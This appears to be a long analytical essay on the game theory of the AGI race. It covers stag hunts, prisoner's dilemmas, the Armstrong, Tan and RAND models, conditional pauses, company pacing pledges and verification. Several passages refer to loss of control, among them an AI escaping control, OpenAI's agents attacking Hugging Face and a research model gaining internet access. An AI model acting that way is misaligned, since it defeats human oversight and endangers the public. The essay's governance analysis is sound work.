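In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for such a race should want to avoid it for the same reasons. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows from these assumptions, without defending them.

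The first consequence is a danger of war, because a rational rival might attack before the project was finished. The project would be safe from attack only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. But a rival that doesn't understand the stakes isn't racing, so the builder has no need to hurry. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. And a rival that expects to win must be so close behind that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Good security adds to the danger, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb the project.

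The assumptions also make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, and methods of control are most likely to fail during such a leap. An AI that escaped would, by assumption, be stronger than every army in the world.

Finally, an American project meant to defend democracy against China could end democracy at home, a danger that Rendall and colleagues also see.

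Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. For that to be true, a state must be worse off building alone than if nobody built. Showing that a race would be terrible for everyone isn't enough to establish this condition, since that is equally true in a prisoner's dilemma. Their three dangers do support it, because all three remain when the rival holds back. The danger of war might even increase, since a rival that had stopped would have no chance of winning the race.

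The August post's formula shows how these dangers combine. With doom valued at −5 and a 10% risk of losing control, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the project also has a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as doom, the total risk rises to 19%, above the 16.7% crossover, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

An example in Katzke and Futerman also shows why rational states might race regardless. In the example, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence that has a 10% chance of escaping control. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and the American government considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because holding back is the greater risk. It would stop if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%.

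The argument is strong when applied to a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate or to avoid domination. It is much weaker when applied to a company that wants customers, because such a company needn't believe in a decisive military advantage. A ruler who expected to command the AI personally might also see the third danger that Katzke and Futerman warn about, the concentration of power, as a benefit.

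### More than two builders

The models have two players, but at least four American companies and several Chinese ones are in the race. In the August model, extra builders don't change the crossover, because if all the others have stopped, the last one still faces the choice of a builder with no rivals. But a general halt can last only if the risk exceeds every builder's break-even risk, so it depends on the most reckless builder. Suppose three chief executives have break-even risks of 5%, and a fourth company cares only about its market value and has one of 80%. A 10% risk will stop the first three but not the fourth.

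Trust is also harder in larger groups. Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand can't, and Skyrms cites laboratory evidence that larger groups find it harder to cooperate in a stag hunt. If each of three rivals independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all three do is only about 51%.

A state isn't a single player either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that a governing party also has elections to win, which may lead it to choose something bad for the country in the long run. But governments can reduce the number of players. If the US and Chinese governments each controlled the companies on their own territory, a race among ten builders would become a race between two.

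### More than two choices

Besides stopping or racing, a builder could build slowly and carefully, as Amodei proposes, and this third option changes the game. The table shows what a builder gets in the stag hunt with doom at −20, assuming that building carefully carries a 4% risk and that a careful builder always loses to one that races.

| The builder | Rival holds back | Rival builds carefully | Rival races |
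|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −1.76 | −2.9 |
| Builds carefully | +0.16 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| Races | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2 |

Holding back together is no longer an equilibrium. The careful project's risk is below the break-even risk of 4.8%, so a builder whose rival has stopped gains 0.16 by starting a careful project. Both building carefully is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. By building carefully, the builders can avoid the worst outcome and get −0.8 instead of −2, but they can no longer sustain the best outcome, in which both hold back. Progress in safety can therefore make a slower race possible but a complete halt harder to sustain.

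Builders decide month after month whether to go on, and each can respond to what the other did before. Skyrms shows that this repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In each round of his example, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. Suppose each player either always defects, or cooperates until the other defects and then defects from then on. Two players who start by cooperating get an average total of 7.5 each. A player who always defects against such a partner gets 4 in the first round but an average total of only 7, so defecting is no longer the better choice.

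If the chance of another round is below 50%, however, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. This makes agreements harder to sustain between builders close to superintelligence. Early in the race, a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to retaliate for years. Near the end, breaking it once might win the race and leave no rival able to retaliate.

When the game is repeated, a choice that looks better in every round can also leave both builders worse off overall. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who develop AI unsafely get 2 each in a round, and two who develop it safely get only 1. Judged one round at a time, this is Deadlock, and the players seem to have nothing to regret. But unsafe players accumulate a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect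 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the total risk exceeds about 13%, both can expect to do better by always being safe.

### Payoffs that nobody can measure

Nobody knows whether doom is five or twenty times as bad as winning is good, and the number chosen can determine which game the builders are in. Analysts who start from different payoffs reach different conclusions. Two RAND publications start from the prisoner's dilemma: *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026). In Root's game, the American and Chinese players end up sabotaging each other.

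But a builder needs less information than the objection suggests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the definitions of these games depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes. A chief executive doesn't have to put a number on extinction to know whether they would keep building if everyone else stopped.

Rough numbers are also sometimes enough to show which game the builders face. If the risk is somewhere between 1% and 40%, the range that Carlsmith found, the August model gives a stag hunt across that whole range when doom is more than 99 times as bad as winning is good, and a prisoner's dilemma across it when doom is less than 1.5 times as bad. The post argues that the heads of the leading companies should already see a stag hunt, since Amodei and Musk put the danger at 10% or more and doom is surely at least nine times as bad as winning is good. That seems right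 for a chief executive who is rich, healthy and fond of life as it is, but it is less clear for Musk, who said he would board the rocket.

The builders may also disagree about the risk. Suppose both value doom at −20, but one thinks its probability is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%. Both would prefer neither building to both building. But if the pessimist stopped, the optimist would gain 0.58 by going ahead. The pessimist can work this out and so expects the optimist to build. By the pessimist's estimate, holding back alone is worth −4.8 and racing is worth −4, so the pessimist races too. No promise from the pessimist would change this, but evidence that convinced the optimist that the risk was above 4.8% would turn the game into a stag hunt for both.

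## When rational builders race despite the danger

The pessimist in the last example raced only because the optimist was going to, but builders who agree completely about the danger can still end up racing. Each may gain by being a little less careful than the others, or a catastrophe may hit them all equally, so none can escape it by holding back.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

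The value of *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If *μ* is 0.5, a team with no skill and no precautions beats a team with the highest possible skill that takes every precaution. If *μ* is 5, dropping all precautions makes up for only a fifth of the skill gap between the best possible team and the worst.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

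Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, *μ* is 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point becomes about one point more likely to win, and it bears the extra risk only when it wins, which is about half the time. Both teams therefore gain by cutting safety. They stop when safety reaches 0.5, because winning is then worth half as much, and a better chance of it no longer outweighs the added risk. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but half of all wins now end in disaster, so its expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

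For *n* teams with enmity *e*, the risk of disaster in this case is 1 − *μ* / (*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas.

| *μ* | Enmity | Teams | Risk if they know nobody's skill | Risk if they know only their own | Risk if they know everyone's |
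|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Each team is less likely to win, so it suffers from its own recklessness less often, while edging ahead is as useful as before. The last two rows are the exception, where teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. There, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five teams than out of two.

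Less enmity reduces the risk. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams don't know anyone's skill. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level to 0.3 or below. If it chose 0.4, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. A leader that is far ahead can take every precaution, but two teams that know they are evenly matched will take hardly any.

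Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were roughly in the position of a team that doesn't know its own skill, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Today's leading companies are probably closer to the last column, since they are within a few months of one another and outsiders constantly compare their models.

An important limitation of the model is that no team can decline to build. The highest risks in the table also depend on an enmity of 1, which means a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. Rescaling the earlier payoffs (+1 for winning, −1 for losing and −20 for doom) to fit the model gives an enmity of only about 0.1. Two teams with a *μ* of 1 that know each other's skill then face a 9% risk of disaster, compared with 30% if doom is −5 and 67% if doom is no worse than losing. So builders who fear death much more than defeat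 take far more precautions. The middle column is less reliable when enmity is low, because its formula gives a one in three risk for two teams with a *μ* of 1 and no enmity, even though both could simply take every precaution.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

The prospect of a worse catastrophe makes these teams more careful because each decides how dangerous its own AI will be. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe stops mattering once the only open question is who deploys first.

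In Tan's model, two builders do research on AGI, and either can end the race at any moment by deploying it. The longer they have worked on safety, the higher the probability *π* that the AGI will be safe. Deploying costs *I*. If the AGI is safe, it produces a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it isn't, both builders lose *D*. Their payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
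- Letting the rival deploy: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when the builder compares them. The builder deploys if the prize exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which does not include *D*. Tan notes that the same holds with more than two builders.

The next table shows the effect for a prize of 1, a 10% risk, a deployment cost of 0.1 and a follower who gets nothing.

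| Cost of catastrophe | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Gain from going first | Prize at which deploying is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 20 | −1.2 | −2 | 0.8 | 2.33 |
| 100 | −9.2 | −10 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

In the second row, the builder expects to lose 1.2 by deploying and deploys anyway, because it would lose 2 by letting its rival do so. It would deploy for any prize above 0.11, even though it expects a loss whenever the prize is below 2.33. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

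This reverses the usual advice about risky, irreversible investments, which is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Waiting saves an ordinary company its money if a rival's product fails, but if a rival deploys an unsafe AGI, a builder that waited suffers the same disaster as the rival.

The cancellation is exact only if the risk is the same whoever deploys. Suppose the builder thinks its own AGI has a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's has a 12% risk. The difference of two percentage points is worth 0.4 to the builder if a catastrophe costs 20, and 2 if it costs 100. Tan calls this value the "saviour premium". Even the smaller premium exceeds the deployment cost of 0.1, so the builder would deploy an AGI that was otherwise worthless to it. If both builders think they are the safer one, both have this extra reason to hurry. But a builder that knew its rival's risk was two points lower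 would let the rival deploy if a catastrophe cost 100.

Tan expects that a "warning shot", a limited disaster comparable to Chernobyl, wouldn't by itself frighten builders into cooperating, though many people hope it would. If it convinces a builder that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 instead of 20, both of the builder's options look worse by the same amount, so its choice doesn't change. If the builder also believes that it is safer than its rival, the warning gives it more reason to hurry. A disaster might instead show that failure is more likely than people thought, but in the example, raising the risk from 10% to 50% only reduces the gain from going first from 0.8 to 0.4. The gain doesn't disappear until the risk reaches 90%.

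The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a small warning shot. In September the heads of the leading companies supported a slower pace, but none of those companies has given up its place at the frontier. This is consistent with Tan's prediction, but also with a stag hunt in which nobody wants to stop first.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. One way is to share the prize. In the example, a builder would rather let its rival go first if the follower were guaranteed more than 44% of the prize. Another way is to require each builder to put down a deposit before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, the builder loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, so the deposit would have to be more than eight times the prize to deter it. But under the rule as Tan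 describes it, a builder that skips certification always loses the deposit, so slightly more than 0.8 times the prize would be enough. Somebody would still have to collect the deposit from every builder, including states.

### Two games from RAND

Abraham and colleagues study an earlier decision, in which two countries choose how fast to develop AGI. Each can follow a baseline strategy or accelerate by neglecting safety. One of them is certain to get AGI, and if both choose the same strategy, they are equally likely to get it first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c*. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that holds back still builds, but carefully.

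To compare this game with the earlier ones, suppose coming first is worth +1, coming second is worth −1, and a country that accelerates alone has a 90% chance of coming first. If the risk of doom is 10%, *c* is 0.5 when doom is worth −5 and 2 when it is worth −20. These values of *c* leave out the loss of the prize, which doom would also destroy.

| What a country gets if | *c* is 0.5 | *c* is 2 |
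|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 0 | 0 |
| It accelerates alone | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Both accelerate | −0.5 | −2 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | −1.3 | −2.8 |

The left column is a prisoner's dilemma, and the right column is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and a baseline country has a probability *x* of beating one that accelerates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

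(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the danger. Here it is 0.8. If cutting corners helped less, so that a baseline country still won 40% of the time, this gain would be only 0.2, and restraint would be stable even with a *c* of 0.5.

In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates gains 0.8 by accelerating too. It bears *c* either way, so *c* cancels, as Tan also found. When the rival holds back, *c* doesn't cancel, because the country can avoid it by holding back as well.

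Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and neither earns anything before AGI arrives, then with a *c* of 0.5 the threat is enough to prevent acceleration when AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond, so quicker detection makes restraint easier. The result is somewhat too hopeful, because accelerating doesn't make AGI arrive sooner in this model.

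Profits earned before AGI arrives can make racing rational even when the danger outweighs the prize. In the case with a *c* of 2, suppose each country commits to one strategy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country whose rival holds back will still accelerate if doing so brings in more than about 0.13 a round in extra profits. If the chance is 1%, extra profits of 0.012 a round are enough, because the country can collect them for much longer before it faces the danger. Two companies might therefore race for years for the revenue, although each would stop if only the final prize and danger counted.

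In Root's model, the United States and China can also sabotage each other. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in a single round each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI might make possible), repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The countries can cooperate to stop the technology from spreading only when the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

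Repetition helps in one RAND game and hurts in the other. Root's result may be gloomier because a threat to retaliate restrains a rival only if the victim will still be able to carry it out, and a wonder weapon or a first strike could prevent that. The threat of sabotage may also be less credible than Root's game implies. Beyond its earlier doubts, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that a state that finished superintelligence quickly enough could stop the other side from attacking at all. If so, the threat of attack gives a state another reason to hurry.

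### Why the models disagree

Tan concludes that the size of the potential catastrophe doesn't affect whether builders race, while the August post and Roussel and colleagues conclude that restraint is stable if the potential catastrophe is large enough. They disagree mostly because of their models' different assumptions about the rival.

The payoffs from the August post show how rational builders can race despite the danger. Winning is worth +1, losing is worth −1, and the risk is 10%. The table shows what a builder gains by building instead of holding back.

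| Value of doom | Gain if the rival builds | Gain if the rival holds back | Builds if the rival's chance of building exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.9 | +0.4 | Any chance |
| −20 | +0.9 | −1.1 | 55% |
| −100 | +0.9 | −9.1 | 91% |

If the rival builds, both of the builder's options contain the same 10% chance of doom, so the gain is 0.9 however terrible doom is. If the rival holds back, only one option contains that chance, and the size of doom matters a great deal. When the rival has a probability *q* of building, the expected gain is

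(1 − *p*)*W* − (1 − *q*)*p*|*D*|

where *p* is the risk, *W* the value of winning and |*D*| the size of the loss. The builder counts the danger only in proportion to the chance that its rival would have held back. If *q* is 1, the danger drops out, which is Tan's case.

Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first survives, so a more destructive war requires a larger prize to justify a first strike. But when the follower gets nothing, Tan's formula for that prize is the same as the formula for the prize at which deploying AGI is worth zero. A builder whose rival would hold back is therefore in the same position as the nuclear power, and the catastrophe should deter it too.

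Tan ignores that possibility on the grounds that the race has already begun, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before it starts. But a company that has started racing can still stop. Suppose Tan's two builders, facing a catastrophe that costs 20, both keep working on safety until the risk has halved three times, from 10% to 1.25%. An even chance of leading or following is then worth about +0.19 to each of them, compared with −1.6 if one deploys now. Each would prefer to wait if it knew that the other would. Tan omits this option by comparing deploying first only with following.

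Tan's model fits best at the very end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nobody can persuade it to stop. It fits badly while both builders still have years of work ahead and can watch each other. The model can also be self-fulfilling. If each builder believes the other will deploy whatever happens, both set *q* at 1, ignore the catastrophe and race, so each sees the other behave as expected.

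Whether information about rivals makes builders safer depends on what they learn. A builder has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has slowed down. This explains why Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, while Abraham and colleagues want countries to verify what their rivals are doing. In practice, inspectors would probably reveal both how close a rival is and whether it has slowed down. Tan expects good monitoring to calm a leader while its rival is far from finishing, but fears that near the end of the race, monitoring could panic the laggard into deploying an unsafe AGI first.

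### Which model fits a given race

A builder can narrow down which game it is in by checking these facts:

1. Whether it would go ahead if it knew that every rival had stopped. If so, the game is a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, and trust alone won't help.
2. Whether the rival will build regardless. Useful evidence includes how close the rival is to finishing, what it did when a competitor last slowed down, and whether it could find out in time that this builder had stopped. If *q* is close to 1, Tan's model fits. If it isn't, and the builder would stop if its rivals did, the race is a stag hunt.
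3. Whether the danger is the same whoever wins, and whether a second project adds to it. In the RAND game with a *c* of 2, suppose the cost rises to 3 when both countries accelerate. A country then gets −3 by joining the race and −2.8 by holding back, so it should hold back even if its rival won't.
4. How much the loser keeps. If the loser gets nearly half the prize, Tan's builders have little reason to go first.
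5. How far cutting corners can change the order of finish. If skill matters much more than haste, or the leader is well ahead, Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a low risk even though everyone builds.
6. How much the builder earns on the way by moving fast. If it earns a lot, it may keep accelerating for the revenue even after its rivals have slowed down.

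## Making restraint conditional on others

A builder in a stag hunt wants to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races. It can try to do this with a conditional pause, which begins or continues only if other builders also halt. The builder then doesn't lose the race by stopping alone, but it still has to decide how far to trust a rival whose work it can't fully see.

### How much trust a pause needs

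In the stag hunt with doom at −20, a builder gets 0 if both pause, −1.1 if only it races, −2 if both race and −2.9 if only it pauses. If *x* is the probability that the rival pauses, then

EV(pause) = *x* × 0 + (1 − *x*) × (−2.9)

EV(race) = *x* × (−1.1) + (1 − *x*) × (−2)

Pausing and racing are equally good for the builder when *x* is 0.45, so pausing is better if the rival is more than 45% likely to pause. The builder loses 0.9 by pausing if the rival races, and 1.1 by racing if the rival would have paused. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.1). A smaller first loss or a larger second loss lowers the threshold. The table shows some invented cases.

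| Change to the example | Pausing is better if the rival's chance of pausing exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Each builder has a 60% chance of catching the other racing in time to respond | 18% |
| Each has a 90% chance of doing so | 4.5% |
| The builders are level, and the pause is a three-month trial | 33% |
| The builder is well ahead, and the pause is a three-month trial | 14% |
| The builder is well ahead, and it can't resume | 60% |
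| A builder that races against a paused rival keeps only half the prize | 37% |
| Losing is worth 0 instead of −1 | 29% |

Verification lowers the threshold in two ways. If a builder catches its rival racing, it can race too and get −2 instead of −2.9. A builder can also expect to gain less from racing first, since its rival will probably notice and respond.

If doom has a payoff of −5, a builder whose rival has paused gains 0.4 by racing, so trust alone can't sustain a pause. Verification removes that gain if the rival has more than a 44% chance of noticing and responding in time, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each builder still needs some confidence that the other will pause: at least 72% if each has a 60% chance of catching the other, and 18% if each has a 90% chance.

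A builder that is ahead loses less from a short pause. In the table, pausing for three months while a rival races cuts a builder's chance of winning from 50% to 20% if the two were level, but only from 90% to 80% if the builder was well ahead. But a permanent pause requires more trust from the leader than from anyone else, because the leader gives up a race it would probably have won. A leader should therefore be more willing than its rivals to try a short pause and less willing to accept a permanent one.

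The measures in the last two rows make cheating less rewarding or losing less harmful. Governments or chip suppliers might punish a company that broke a pause, or the winner might share its gains.

These figures all assume a single rival. If there are three rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the pause, each must be about 77% likely to pause to give a 45% chance that all three do.

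### Irving's plan for a pause that can end

The stronger kind of unilateral pause that Geoffrey Irving proposed in November 2026, in reply to Scott Alexander, works like this:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small-scale research that aims to make models more capable.
2. The company defines the pause for itself, in terms of its own teams and projects. It adds that it would like to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition over time.
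3. It moves the affected staff to products and alignment research, and doesn't simply fire them.
4. It resumes training if its pause doesn't cause others to pause.

Irving thinks the second step makes the plan much easier to start than a general agreement, because the company can choose a definition that least disrupts its other work. The third step addresses the worry that a company halting alone will lose its researchers to rivals. It also keeps some revenue coming in.

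In the calculation above, each builder guesses what the other will do, but under Irving's plan the rival chooses after it has seen the first company stop. If the rival is in the same stag hunt, it gets 0 by following and −1.1 by racing on, so it should follow. The first company therefore needs to know only whether its rival fears doom enough to join a real pause, and whether it will believe that this one is real. If there is a 60% chance that the rival fears doom enough, and a 70% chance that such a rival would believe the pause, the chance that it follows is 42%. That is too low for an open-ended pause between level builders, which needs 45%, but high enough for a three-month trial, which needs 33%.

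Alignment work during the trial could make the trial even more attractive. If the company published results that reduced everyone's risk from 10% to 9%, the threshold for the trial would fall from 33% to 24%.

Irving argues that companies don't always find it easier to agree to pause if others do than to pause outright, even though the condition protects them. A company that makes a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. An order to stop training is much easier to carry out than an order to stop once rivals seem sufficiently likely to do the same.

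I find this persuasive as a point about companies, but it also causes trouble for Irving's fourth step.

A company that pauses on a trial basis must still judge whether others have followed, which is hard to settle if a rival delays one training run but starts another. By then the company also has investors who would like it to conclude that the trial has failed. It could reduce the problem by announcing in advance the date of its decision and what would count as following.

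### What builders have proposed and done

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development (Axios). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

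Frontier lab employees signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. They did not promise to slow down, or ask anyone else to do so yet, but tools for slowing down take time to build. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods. In a statement he reproduces, OpenAI backed the effort and wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

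OpenAI has paused its own work twice. The first pause, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), followed the attack on Hugging Face. The second ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that a leading company can survive stopping for a week or two. They provide little evidence about whether rivals would follow a longer halt, because OpenAI stopped to deal with its own accidents.

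Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, but the other two depend on other companies and governments. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk responded favourably. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

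An endorsement requires little sacrifice, however, and the second step needs a government. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without one. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Donald Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, though it may extend this. The company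 also postponed starting to train its next model from November to January, and will delay again if its safety and security work is not far enough along.

Anthropic used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that over 100 employees moved to safety work. Using the delay this way resembles the third step of Irving's plan, but Anthropic has not stopped capability research or tied the delay to what its rivals do.

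The waiting period would probably delay superintelligence by only a few months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated it using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

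Suppose the risk is 10% and safety work halves it each year. An extra 37 days would reduce the risk to 9.3%, 126 days to 7.9%, one year to 5%, and two years to 2.5%. Gould and Bostock think Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

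Anthropic has adopted 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 for everyone. We would expect this gap in a stag hunt, where a company will do a little alone and much more if its rivals must do the same. But a company that merely wanted to look careful might also choose 14 days. The six-week training delay is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic lost time at the frontier and, by Amodei's account, no accident forced the delay.

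### Do such rules protect the incumbents?

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) similarly suggests that the companies may want rules to cement their position and block new competitors.

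The timing of some calls encourages this suspicion. Scientific American points out that Anthropic's June proposal came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Amodei's worries did not make him delay the sale, and concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. *What Dario Amodei’s recent call for a pause on AI gets wrong* (Ramos, 2026) supports stronger governance of AI but warns against giving developers too much influence over it.

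The critics get some support from Amodei himself, who wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that are ahead would keep their lead if everyone slowed down equally.

Amodei has a partial reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that companies which comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for a single weak federal standard and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

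Whether a rule favours incumbents also depends on what it requires. A $50 million audit would use up 0.05% of annual revenue at a company that takes in $100 billion, but half at a start-up that takes in $100 million. By contrast, a required waiting period before using a new frontier model mostly slows the companies with the best models. If it applies only to them, it helps their rivals catch up.

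Suspicion about the builder's motives matters less to the builder's decision than to the public's. A self-interested company in a stag hunt would sincerely want a law that stopped everyone, and would also want the law to preserve its lead. If the law does preserve its lead, the company gives up less by refraining and is more likely to comply. The critics are right that the company's greater willingness to comply is a poor reason to let it write the law.

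### What can be verified

An evaluator with an employee's access can check whether a company is running a large training job it has declared, whether it is using a new model for research during a waiting period, and whether it has moved staff as promised. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, including METR. Amodei adds that a White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

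Karpf objects that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties, while the evaluators Amodei describes have no such power behind them. This objection is strong if the builders are in a prisoner's dilemma but weaker if they are in a stag hunt, where each builder mainly needs to know that the others are keeping the pause. A truthful report can provide that assurance even if the evaluator can't fine anyone, but the evaluator must be free to tell a builder's rivals what it finds quickly.

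Evaluators can verify a halt more easily than a slower pace. METR had access to Anthropic but could only estimate that AI had sped up the company's work by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 3. If a company promised to go no faster than 1.5 times its old pace, nobody could reliably tell whether it had kept its promise.

Evaluators would also find it hard to verify what happens in places they cannot visit. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, the supporter of a pause explains that companies could stop training new models and still let customers use existing ones. That would make a pause much cheaper. But the data centres would keep running, so activity at one would not be enough to show that somebody was cheating. Evaluators could miss small experiments that need few chips but lead to better methods, and so far no inspectors can check a secret project in China.

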